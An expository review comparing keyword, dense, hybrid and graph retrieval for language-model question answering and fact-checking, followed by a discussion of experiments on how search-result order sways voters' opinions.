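Extraction errors are the best-measured problem. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's triples with 239 reference triples from 20 passages. The model found 55.2% of the reference triples (recall), and 68.4% of the triples it extracted matched the reference (precision). Some of the unmatched triples may be correct relations that the reference left out. Recall was 65.7% on the ten shortest passages and 48.5% on the ten longest. Newer models probably extract more, but the later Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse on both measures.

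Language models can also add relations that aren't in the source. Edge and colleagues illustrate extraction with a text saying that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have just begun trading. The extracted relation is that Quantum owned NeoChip until NeoChip went public, which is plausible but not stated in the text. They acknowledge that extracted relations may not be explicit in the text.

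Wang and colleagues point out that HippoRAG 2 discards the wording of each relation when it builds the graph. "Covered by the warranty" and "excluded from the warranty" would then create the same link. The answering model can still distinguish the two because it receives the original passage.

Well-connected entities can bias the search towards them. In a full graph, thousands of passages would contain "footballer", and each would receive that node's score. HippoRAG gives rare entities in the question more starting weight, and removing this adjustment cut recall in the top five by 0.3 to 4.0 points. But the adjustment doesn't affect common nodes that the walk reaches later, and it does nothing when the question names only one entity. None of these experiments measures the bias separately from other effects.

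The model can also miss facts that GraphRAG's summaries leave out, because it answers from the summaries instead of the sources. When a community is too large to summarise in full, the software prioritises its best-connected entities. In the heater shop, a summary could keep the 30-day rule, which might link to every product, and drop the exception for breakdowns, which might link to only a few. The comparisons below include the effect of any such omissions in GraphRAG's overall scores but don't measure it separately.

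### Results by type of question

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the main methods with the same answering model, Llama 3.3 70B. HippoRAG 2 starts its walk from the results of the dense retriever NV-Embed-v2, so comparing the two shows what the graph adds. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100:

| Question set | BM25 | NV-Embed-v2 | GraphRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
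| Single facts: Natural Questions | 59.0 | 61.9 | 46.9 | 63.3 |
| Single facts: PopQA | 49.9 | 55.7 | 48.1 | 56.2 |
| Linked facts: MuSiQue | 28.8 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Linked facts: 2WikiMultiHopQA | 51.2 | 61.5 | 58.6 | 71.0 |
| Linked facts: HotpotQA | 63.4 | 75.3 | 68.6 | 75.5 |
| Linked facts: LV-Eval | 5.9 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| Long stories: NarrativeQA | 18.3 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 25.9 |

The graph added 9.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions centre on named entities, and between 0.2 and 3.1 points on the other sets. GraphRAG trailed dense retrieval on six of the seven sets. On Natural Questions, it scored below the 54.9 that the same model reached with no documents, though wordy answers also lower the score.

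Linked facts in group conversations gave the opposite result. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORG-AGENT*, used 745 questions about messages between colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Question type (number) | BM25 | Dense | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts linked across messages (182) | 36.3 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 8.2 |
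| Revised facts and decisions (107) | 15.9 | 12.2 | 18.7 | 0.9 |
| Ambiguous terms (106) | 14.2 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| References to the asker (49) | 42.9 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 14.3 |
| Times and order of events (162) | 41.4 | 25.3 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| No answer in the history (139) | 68.3 | 66.9 | 79.9 | 78.4 |

The graph methods did best on questions whose answer was not in the history. A system that finds little evidence will tend to say there is no answer, so doing well on these questions is a weak sign of good retrieval. On the 606 questions that did have an answer, BM25 got 30.7% right, HippoRAG 2 26.1%, dense retrieval 25.6% and GraphRAG 5.4%.

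BM25 may have beaten HippoRAG 2 on linked facts here because the text was chat messages. A Wikipedia article usually names its subject and states relations outright, but a chat message may just be "yes, move it to Friday". A model that extracts relations from one message at a time can miss the connection, which is in the reply thread.

### Cost and accuracy as the collection grows

Wang and colleagues' July 2026 test on a growing collection of company documents also covered graph methods. Besides HippoRAG 2 and GraphRAG, they tested LightRAG, another system that uses a language model to extract entities and relations. The last column gives their estimate of the language-model work needed to index all 511,959 documents, with one copy of the model running:

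| Method | 1,144 documents | 6,980 | 131,876 | 511,959 | Estimated full build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 55.2 | 50.5 | None |
| Dense | 58.1 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 29.9 | None (embeddings only) |
| HippoRAG 2 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 41.0 | Not built | 2.9 billion tokens, 3 days |
| GraphRAG | 45.9 | 38.4 | Not built | Not built | 7.9 billion tokens, 50 days |
| LightRAG | 48.0 | Not built | Not built | Not built | 102 billion tokens, 4 years |

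LightRAG's build time grew faster than the collection because it kept rewriting merged entities. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve in which build time grows as the collection size raised to the power 1.36, so doubling the collection multiplies build time by about 2.6. The largest collection LightRAG finished indexing had only 2,254 documents, so the four-year figure is a long extrapolation.

HippoRAG 2's accuracy is a bigger problem than the computing it requires. It trailed BM25 by 14 points on the largest collection it indexed. The computing needed to build the index grew almost in proportion to the size of the collection, and a company could manage three days of computing.

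The test may understate what graphs can do. The 470 questions based on specific documents average about 1.5 relevant documents each, so many don't require linking facts across documents. The misleading documents also put graph search at a disadvantage, as they did dense retrieval. But when Wang and colleagues reworded about 150 questions, BM25 still led HippoRAG 2 by 60.1 to 54.9 on a collection of 2,254 documents.

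When an agent could also search the graphs repeatedly, LightRAG's score on the smallest collection rose from 48.6 to 70.8 and HippoRAG 2's from 66.7 to 75.2, but GraphRAG's fell from 47.4 to 40.9. LightRAG's standard search had evidently missed a lot of relevant information in its index. On a collection of 42,587 documents, the agent no longer improved on HippoRAG 2's own search.

Indexing cost hardly matters for a small collection. HippoRAG 2 indexed 11,656 passages with GPT-4o-mini for under $2. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) estimates that a GraphRAG index for a terabyte of text would cost either $428,000 or $4.6 million, depending on the configuration. These figures are very rough because the paper extrapolates from a collection of about six megabytes.

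Building a graph can also take much less computation. *Geometric Gain Graph* (2026) links documents by their embeddings, with no language-model calls, and its indexing time rose from 8 to 79 minutes, roughly in proportion to the size of the collection. In Wang and colleagues' test, LinearRAG, which also needs no language model to build its graph, scored 46.2 on the smallest collection, about the same as GraphRAG and LightRAG. These systems also search their graphs differently, so their scores don't isolate the value of the extracted relations. Kashyap, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Structure Should Agentic Graph Memory Build for Text Retrieval*, recommend keeping the search method and answering model fixed and adding structure only where it improves results.

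### An agent that explores an existing graph

The choice between word and embedding matching remains when an agent explores a graph. ARK, the agent in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval*, has one tool that searches the text attached to every node and another that lists a node's neighbours. Both can rank their results with BM25 or with embeddings. The researchers ran ARK both ways on three large graphs, with GPT-4.1 as the model. They measured how often its first result was correct and what share of the correct nodes was in its top 20:

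| Graph | First result, BM25 | First result, dense | Top 20, BM25 | Top 20, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 55.8% | 47.1% | 60.6% | 58.1% |
| MAG, research papers | 73.4% | 75.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| PRIME, biomedicine | 48.2% | 43.2% | 69.5% | 68.6% |

Changing the matching method shifted first-result accuracy by 2.5 to 8.7 points, but top-20 recall by at most 2.5 points. The choice of matching method would therefore matter more for an agent that acts on the first result than for one that reads all 20.

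The evidence is mixed on the researchers' view that dense retrieval's advantage in single searches doesn't carry over to agents. In single searches on the Amazon graph, BM25 beat both dense retrievers they list. On MAG, the better of the two led BM25 by 12 points in single searches, while dense retrieval led by only 2.5 points inside ARK. But ARK used a different embedding model, which could explain part of the drop.

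Access to the links mattered far more than the matching method on two of the graphs. In an experiment using a tenth of the test questions, removing the neighbour tool cut first-result accuracy from 79.2% to 30.5% on MAG and from 49.2% to 23.1% on PRIME. On Amazon, where most questions describe a product in words, accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 54.5%.

Those gains are probably larger than a company would get from its own documents. The three graphs draw on existing databases with labelled relations, and the test questions are synthetic. A company would first have to extract a graph from its policies and manuals, which would introduce errors. Even with a good graph, ARK often failed on MAG and PRIME without ever using the neighbour tool. It had the links but apparently didn't detect that the question depended on them.

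## Keyword, dense, hybrid and graph retrieval in one fact-checker

Retrieval methods are hard to compare across studies because the answering model and the packet size usually change too. Pavlíček and colleagues (November 2026) kept both fixed in a single fact-checking system and varied how it finds evidence. When the system searched all of Wikipedia, keyword search found much less of the right evidence than hybrid search, yet the verdicts were about equally accurate. The size of the collection affected accuracy far more than the search method did, mainly because the model began to rule on claims it should have left open.

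The 293 claims come from three public sets. FEVER (100 claims) and FEVER 2.0 (93) contain statements about Wikipedia topics, and FEVER 2.0 was designed to be harder for automatic checkers. AVeriTeC (100) contains real-world claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. A judge, the open-weights model Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, reads the evidence packet and answers "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information", the last of which is an abstention. Fixed rules then check the verdict and can replace it with an abstention.

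### Tracing evidence from collection to verdict

Annotators had marked the evidence that settles each claim. Every passage keeps a record of its source, so software can look for the marked evidence at each stage:

1. Collection: is the marked evidence there at all?
2. Candidate list: is it among the passages, 40 at most, that a search returns?
3. Evidence packet: is it among the passages, eight at most, that the judge reads?
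4. Judge's verdict: does it match the annotators' label?
5. Final verdict: does it still match after the rules have run?

On the Wikipedia claims, the evidence is complete if every sentence of at least one marked set is present.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The search found the sentence marked as evidence, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because that verdict had no supporting passage behind it, a rule replaced it with an abstention. The final answer was wrong, and a better retriever could not have prevented the error.

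### Small collections with little left to find

The first comparison used collections that contained only marked evidence, with 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten annotator notes per AVeriTeC claim. With a reranker, dense and hybrid search led to correct verdicts on the same claims, for an accuracy of 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. Keyword search scored 1.0, 4.3 and 2.0 points lower, which could be chance. The graph condition returned the same packets as dense search for all 293 claims.

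These ties were almost certain in advance, so they don't show how useful graphs are. For FEVER, a dense list of 40 candidates already contained all but six of the 46 passages. The graph could add only those six, which dense search had ranked last, and the reranker put none of them in a packet. The graph could add at most 12 passages for FEVER 2.0 and none for AVeriTeC.

Pavlíček and colleagues meant this comparison as a control to expose errors that arise after retrieval. Hybrid search put complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. The judge had the complete evidence in 56 of those 62 cases.

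### Twenty million passages

The full Wikipedia collection has 5.4 million pages, split into 20.8 million two-sentence passages. Each AVeriTeC claim has its own archive of web pages, and together the archives contain 55 million passages. Pavlíček and colleagues ran keyword, dense and hybrid search over both collections with the same judge, reranker and packet limits. They did not build a graph for either collection, so the study contains no informative test of graph retrieval.

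| Search method | FEVER, complete evidence (of 66) | FEVER, correct | FEVER 2.0, complete evidence (of 62) | FEVER 2.0, correct | AVeriTeC, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 43 | 66.0% | 43 | 55.9% | 38.0% |
| Dense | 54 | 65.0% | 57 | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Hybrid | 54 | 62.0% | 55 | 57.0% | 36.0% |

On FEVER, keyword search retrieved complete evidence for 11 fewer claims than hybrid search but still led to four more correct verdicts. This may be partly because the evidence column covers only the 66 claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, while accuracy also covers 34 claims whose correct answer is "not enough information". A retriever that misses evidence could lose a few correct verdicts in the first group and gain as many in the second. There is no breakdown by label for keyword search, so we can't tell whether this happened.

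A packet can also contain good evidence that nobody has marked. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that volunteers re-examined 618 claims that at least one competing system had got wrong. They found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled supported or refuted, and 280 of those sets were single sentences.

The judge also sometimes reaches the right verdict without the evidence written for the claim. A companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), gave the same 9B model packets for 300 AVeriTeC claims, but filled them only with passages written for other claims. The model still gave a verdict on 43 of the claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the annotators' labels. It may have learned the answers in training, or some of the passages may have been relevant.

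With hybrid search, accuracy can depend only loosely on whether the packet contains the marked evidence. When the collection grew to all of Wikipedia, the number of the 66 FEVER claims with complete evidence in the packet fell from 65 to 54, but the number with correct verdicts fell only from 57 to 56. On FEVER 2.0, the number of claims with complete evidence fell from 62 to 55, while correct verdicts rose from 44 to 45.

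### The loss of correct abstentions

Overall accuracy with hybrid search still fell by 19 points on FEVER and 17 on FEVER 2.0 when the collection grew. Nearly all of that loss came from claims that the judge should have left open:

| Claims | Correct, small collection | Correct, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
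| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |
| AVeriTeC, supported or refuted (87) | 59 | 34 |
| AVeriTeC, other labels (13) | 6 | 2 |

Suppose a claim names an actor's favourite food, and Wikipedia has a page on the actor that never mentions food. The small collection has nothing about the actor, so the judge sees passages about other people and abstains. A search of the full collection returns passages about the actor, and the judge may treat a detail in them as support or contradiction. Of the 51 errors on these claims in the full collection, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", and three were failed runs.

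The results from the small collections are consistent with this explanation. For 39 of the 65 claims in the two "not enough information" groups, the collections contained nothing on the claim's subject, and the system got one wrong. For the other 26, they contained sentences marked for a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. Errors were therefore much more common when related text was present, even in a collection of only about 50 passages. This isn't a controlled test, because the two groups contain different claims.

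Better retrieval may make the problem worse. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that the irrelevant passages retrievers rank higher are more misleading to a model. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages among the top results even more misleading. The fact-checker also reranks its candidates.

Evidence from question answering is mixed. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that every model it tested often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when its context was insufficient. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models explicitly told to abstain, and they answered at most 3% of questions when the packet held only related passages without the answer. They answered 41.6% when Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer. Fact-checking may be more vulnerable to merely related text because a question requires a specific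 name or date, while a verdict can rest on any detail that seems to fit or clash with the claim.

Some of the lost abstentions may not be errors. *FEVER* (2018) reserves "not enough information" for claims that nothing in Wikipedia can support or refute, but annotators can miss a relevant page. The volunteers who re-examined the 618 FEVER claims moved 87 from "not enough information" to one of the other labels. Systems had got these claims wrong, so the share relabelled this way is probably lower among ordinary claims. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the packets supported the judge's extra verdicts.

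The choice of judge probably matters as well. When ten models read identical packets from small collections, they abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The 9B model used in the main comparison abstained least. In the companion study, a 27B model from the same family ruled on 21 of the 300 claims when the packet lacked their evidence, compared with 43 for the 9B model. But when the packet included the evidence, the larger model got 156 claims right and the smaller one 186, because the larger one also abstained on many claims that it could have decided. A more cautious judge might recover some of the lost abstentions but give fewer correct verdicts elsewhere.

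The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have affected the results, so they also ran hybrid search on 714 new Wikipedia claims. With hybrid search, the system correctly labelled 13 of 72 "not enough information" claims (18%) on FEVER and 54 of 166 (33%) on FEVER 2.0. The rates on the original claims were 18% and 26%, so the low rate of correct abstentions isn't limited to those claims.

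This matters for any agent that may get a question its collection can't answer. A customer might ask whether a shop repairs heaters it didn't sell, when the shop has no rule about that. The search will still return the nearest rules, and they will usually look more relevant if the collection is larger.

The pattern is different on AVeriTeC, where most of the lost verdicts were on supported and refuted claims. Changing the collection also changed the evidence there from annotators' notes to raw web pages. Of the 99 claims that cite web pages, only 39 had every cited page in their archive, and hybrid search returned all the cited pages for six of those 39. Missing pages can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because it was 33 points on those 39 claims and 25 points on the 60 with a page missing.

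### Identical requests, different verdicts

Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the hybrid run over the full collections to see how much verdicts vary when the setup stays the same. The judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims and still changed its verdict on 32. Ten correct verdicts became wrong and 11 wrong ones became correct, so the number of correct verdicts rose only from 151 to 152.

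The scores for each set moved more between hybrid search's two runs. FEVER rose from 62.0% to 66.0%, matching keyword search, FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6%, and AVeriTeC rose from 36.0% to 38.0%. Most gaps between retrievers are therefore no larger than the gap between two runs of the same retriever. The main exception is dense search's lead on FEVER 2.0, but its lead over hybrid search's first run is six claims out of 93, too few to reliably distinguish from chance. The loss of 18 correct abstentions on FEVER is much too large to be variation between runs, since the repeat changed only four FEVER verdicts from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

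The judge's settings should have made its answers repeatable, but did so only sometimes. Two consecutive runs gave identical replies on all 714 new claims. The researchers suspect that text cached on the server affected the replies, but they didn't test this. Repeating a run immediately may therefore understate how much an agent's decisions vary over a week or a month.

A later run came closer to isolating the effect of the evidence because the server kept the model loaded throughout, which nearly eliminated the variation on identical requests. One procedure, called the question ledger, writes up to three questions about the claim, searches for each, and then makes follow-up searches for any that remain open. It sent the judge a different request than a single search did for 239 of the 293 claims. The judge's verdict changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 40 of those claims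 (17%), and on none of the 54 where the request was the same.

Changing the evidence or just its order changed whether the verdict was right for about one claim in six. But 21 of those changes were corrections and 19 were new errors, so accuracy barely changed. Corrections and errors could also offset each other in the three retrievers' scores on the full collections, but Pavlíček and colleagues don't compare those verdicts claim by claim.

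### What the rules and the search agent added

The rules that check the judge's verdict reduced the number of correct answers by more than the choice of retriever did. With hybrid search over the full collections, the rules replaced 37 verdicts with abstentions. This changed 20 answers from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, and left 11 wrong. The net loss was 14 correct answers, while the best and worst retrievers differed by only eight (159 correct for dense search and 151 for hybrid).

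The most harmful rule in the small collections was a check on who had said what. When a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", the model checks whether the evidence establishes the speaker, the statement and when it was made. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The software applied it to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb.

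The rules can only turn a verdict into an abstention. On the two Wikipedia sets in the small collections, they produced a net gain of one correct answer, but on AVeriTeC they reduced correct answers from 71 to 65. In five cases like the Labor Day one, where the judge's verdict contradicted its own assessment of the passages, following that assessment would have given the right answer. Removing the rules would save some correct verdicts but would also let through verdicts that no passage supports, which readers can't check.

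The researchers also tested an agent that chose between keyword, dense and hybrid search at each step and could search up to six times. On the full collections, it scored 66.0% on FEVER, 51.6% on FEVER 2.0 and 42.0% on AVeriTeC. That was 4 points above a single hybrid search on FEVER, 5 below on FEVER 2.0 and 6 above on AVeriTeC, but all three differences could be due to chance. The agent made eight to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search.

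Despite its extra searches, the agent gave the judge all the marked evidence for fewer claims than the single search did. On FEVER, the agent found complete evidence for 48 claims and kept it in the packet for 43, compared with 54 for the single search. On the 714 new claims, the agent delivered complete evidence for 233 of 488, and the single search did so for 309. The agent's accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search.

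The agent and the single search made different mistakes. The agent got 90 of the 238 new "not enough information" claims right, compared with 67 for the single search, but it did worse on the claims that Wikipedia could settle. A company that replaced a single search with this agent might see little change in accuracy but get a more cautious fact-checker.

These results from a 9B model are weak evidence about search agents in general, because a stronger model might plan its searches better. In the full collections, 71 of the 9B model's 293 investigations ended because it repeated an action, and 103 ended because it reached the step limit. Agents built on GPT-5 and similar models benefited much more from repeated searching on harder research questions.

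### One close precursor can overturn a verdict

A related passage can also mislead a much stronger model. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested how well language models judge whether a research idea is new. They collected 154 ideas from papers that reviewers had praised for originality, and had a language model generate another 154 that they assumed were less novel. A computer science professor, who didn't know which ideas were which, compared 30 pairs and found the human idea more novel every time. In one condition, the model judging the ideas also received five abstracts of earlier work and instructions to assess novelty against them.

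The abstracts raised GPT-5.4's score for judging single ideas only slightly, from 70.5 to 72.5 out of 100. They also turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones, so they must have corrected at least about as many wrong verdicts. The researchers examined ten of the 22, choosing cases where the model gave one verdict in all three calls without the abstracts and the opposite verdict in all three calls with them.

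Five of the ten were novel ideas that the model now rejected, sometimes because of a single close precursor. One idea concerned false perceptions that start in one AI agent and grow as other agents build on them. Without the abstracts, the model called it "substantively original". After the search returned a 2024 paper on a similar build-up of errors in models that process images and text, the model judged the idea "strongly anticipated", although reviewers had credited it with a new task setting. The earlier paper was relevant, but it didn't show that anyone had studied the problem among several agents.

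In the other five cases, the model rejected a generated idea when relying on its own knowledge but accepted it after reading the abstracts. One idea was to learn about taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecules. The model first called this a broad combination of known parts, then concluded that it was new because none of the five abstracts covered the whole idea. It treated those abstracts as if they were the whole literature, and the instruction to judge novelty against the supplied work probably encouraged this.

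These ten cases show how retrieved text can override a correct judgement, but not how often it does. The study compares retrieval only with no retrieval, so it can't show whether keyword or dense search would cause more of these errors. Two retrievers could still lead to opposite verdicts on the same idea if only one found the close precursor.

More searching didn't solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol search the web without limit before judging each idea. It cost ten times as much but scored 78, about the same as GPT-5.4 and 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which were each given five abstracts.

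## How the order of search results changes what people believe

A single retrieved abstract could overturn GPT-5.4's correct judgement of a research idea. Researchers have long tested whether search results can also change people's minds, mostly with mock search engines whose rankings they control. In the largest American experiment, putting pages favourable to one candidate at the top raised that candidate's support by about 19 percentage points. The rise was under 4 points among Indian voters during a real election. Other researchers have confirmed that the pages people read can change their minds, but the evidence that order alone does so is much weaker.

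### Five experiments with a mock search engine

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They called their result the search engine manipulation effect. *America's Digital Shield* (2023), Epstein's testimony to the US Senate, includes the full paper.

The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. They chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, about whom they knew little or nothing. Participants read short biographies, rated the candidates and cast a mock vote. They then had up to 15 minutes to use the mock search engine, which listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. Afterwards they voted again.

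All participants could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages ranked from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Participants spent most of their time on the first screen, so the order largely determined which pages they read.

In the first experiment, 25% of the people with a biased list showed signs of noticing the bias. In the third, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping the results in positions 3 and 28, and nobody appeared to notice. The researchers counted people as aware only if they said something about the rankings had bothered them and then described it as bias, so the experiments probably missed some people who had noticed.

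The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth took place during India's 2014 election, with 2,150 undecided voters. Each of its three groups saw search results that favoured one candidate: Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

### What a 37% shift means

Epstein and Robertson report their results as "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

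Here x is the number of people in the biased groups who, before searching, supported the candidate their list favoured, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the online experiment, 317 of the 700 people with the pro-Gillard list supported Gillard before the search, and 384 of the 700 with the pro-Abbott list supported Abbott, so x is 701. After the search, the numbers were 489 and 472, so x′ is 961. The VMP is (961 − 701) / 701, or 37.1%.

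That is a 37% rise in the number of supporters. As a share of all 1,400 people, support for the favoured candidate rose from 50.1% to 68.6%, or by 18.6 percentage points. The same calculation for all five experiments gives:

| Experiment | People with a biased list | Supporters before | Supporters after | VMP | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
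| San Diego, mild disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

In the online experiment, Gillard gained 24.6 points from the list biased toward her, and Abbott gained 12.6 from his. Gillard also gained 6.3 points in the control group, so people evidently found the pages about her more persuasive in any order. Compared with the control group, the biased lists had almost the same effect for both, 18.3 points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott.

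In India, Gandhi gained 4.1 points among people whose search results favoured him, Kejriwal 2.3 and Modi 4.2. No group saw a neutral list for comparison. The effect is somewhat larger, at 5 to 7 points, if each candidate's change is compared with the change among people whose lists favoured a rival.

The paper's most quoted figures are higher than these. Epstein and Robertson write in its summary that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". In *Watching the watchers*, a critique for AlgorithmWatch, Zweig traces this figure to the India experiment, where the VMP rises from 10.6% to 19.8% if the 56 people who moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured are left out. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company could avoid showing biased rankings to such people. But the company would have to identify them in advance, and excluding people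 because of how they responded will make almost any effect look bigger.

The other famous figure, 80%, is the vote manipulation power (VMP) among moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Zweig mistakenly places it in the India experiment. Epstein and Robertson looked at many overlapping groups, and Zweig rightly objects that some small group will have an extreme result by chance.

### Warning labels and alternating results

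In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people and tested ways to weaken the effect. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election. The participants came from 39 countries, but 86% were from the United States.

Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. A banner stating which candidate the rankings favoured reduced it to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result to show whom that page favoured reduced it to 13.8%. If about half of the participants supported the favoured candidate at the start, support rose by roughly 20, 11 and 7 percentage points respectively.

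The detailed labels also led participants to click more on lower-ranked results, especially from position 16 onward, where the labels showed that the pages began to favour the other candidate. A warning may therefore work partly by leading people to pages they would otherwise have missed.

Without a warning, people who noticed the bias were swayed more than those who didn't. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 67.9% among the 8% who showed awareness of the bias and 36.8% among the rest. With the simple banner, the pattern reversed, with a VMP of 16.7% among those who noticed and 23.6% among those who didn't. The people who noticed were a self-selected group, so these comparisons can't show whether noticing the bias made them more or less persuadable.

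The third remedy, which alternated pages favouring Cameron with pages favouring Miliband as in the control group's list, was the only one that eliminated the effect. This is partly true by definition, because an alternating list favours neither candidate. Alternating also requires someone to judge which side each page takes, which four people did by hand in this experiment. And giving each side equal space suits an election between two candidates better than a medical question, where half the results could be wrong.

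General warnings seem to have less effect. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* describes an experiment in which people searched for information on vaccination and got equal numbers of sites for and against it, in random order. According to Epstein and colleagues, warning people that they might find misleading information had little or no effect on what they knew or thought unless the warning came with clear facts.

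### Opinions on subjects other than elections

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method with 1,137 Americans. They asked whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the topic.

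The number of people who held the opinion their search results favoured rose by 25.0% on AI, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on sexual orientation. On AI, it rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people with a biased list, or by 12.6 percentage points. The bias was not disguised in the AI experiment, and 38% of the people who saw the biased lists noticed it.

Epstein and Li recruited the participants for the AI and fracking experiments in March 2016, so the data are older than the study's publication date suggests. The study extends the original finding to new topics, but doesn't test whether people still respond to rankings the same way.

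### Objections and the authors' replies

Most of this evidence comes from one research group. Epstein is an author of every study described so far except the one on vaccination, and *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* is by its own count the 13th in his group's series on online influence. The group says the effect has replicated many times. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a standard version of the experiment with 208 people gave a VMP of 44.1%. But at least eight of the 15 works that Epstein and Li cite as full or partial replications are their group's own. The result is clearly repeatable with this design, but that doesn't show that it holds under other designs.

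The participants also voted minutes after a single search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might be short-lived but argue that real voters would see biased rankings repeatedly over weeks or months. Epstein's group later reported, in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. Those shifts could still fade once the exposure stops.

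Americans had little reason to care about an old Australian election, so almost any information might have changed their votes. Epstein and Robertson ran the India experiment to answer this objection. It showed an effect on real voters who knew the candidates, but a much smaller one. In the online experiment, too, the effect was smaller among people who said they knew the candidates well (a VMP of 19.3%) than among those who knew little about them (38.7%).

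The most disputed step is from these experiments to actual elections. For a race between two candidates, Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn as:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters are online and 80 of those are undecided, split 40 to 40. A VMP of 25% raises one side's support from 40 to 50 and lowers the other's to 30, which creates a lead of 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate.

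Zweig argues that the formula is wrong because VMP adds up shifts towards both candidates, whereas a real manipulation would favour only one. The objection is right about the paper's description of VMP as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed, since only 10 of the 80 voters in the example change sides, not a quarter of them. The formula still gives the right margin because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

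The inputs are a bigger problem. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* points out that the estimate assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, and that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. The estimate also depends heavily on the VMP. With the 10.6% from India, the same shares of online and undecided voters give a margin of only about 0.6 to 0.8% for a three-way race.

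Epstein has written in ProMarket that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper gives a similar figure, nearly 25%, for the share of national elections won by margins under 3%. Biased rankings might have changed the results of elections that close, but showing that they did would require evidence that Google's rankings favoured the winner strongly enough to change the result.

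### Experiments by other researchers

Medical questions are useful to study because their answers can be right or wrong. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 students whether ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag, were helpful. The right answers came from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the clinical evidence. Each student judged two treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, the student saw ten results, with either eight correct and two wrong or two correct and eight wrong.

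Students answered 43% of the questions correctly without search results, 65% with mostly correct results and 23% with mostly wrong ones. Each mostly wrong list still included two correct pages, one of them in the top three. Half of the students who saw no results correctly answered that cinnamon doesn't help diabetes, but none of those who saw mostly wrong results did.

This experiment changed the mix of pages, and so can't be compared directly with Epstein and Robertson's. It also included a test of order, by putting the first correct page in position 1 or position 3:

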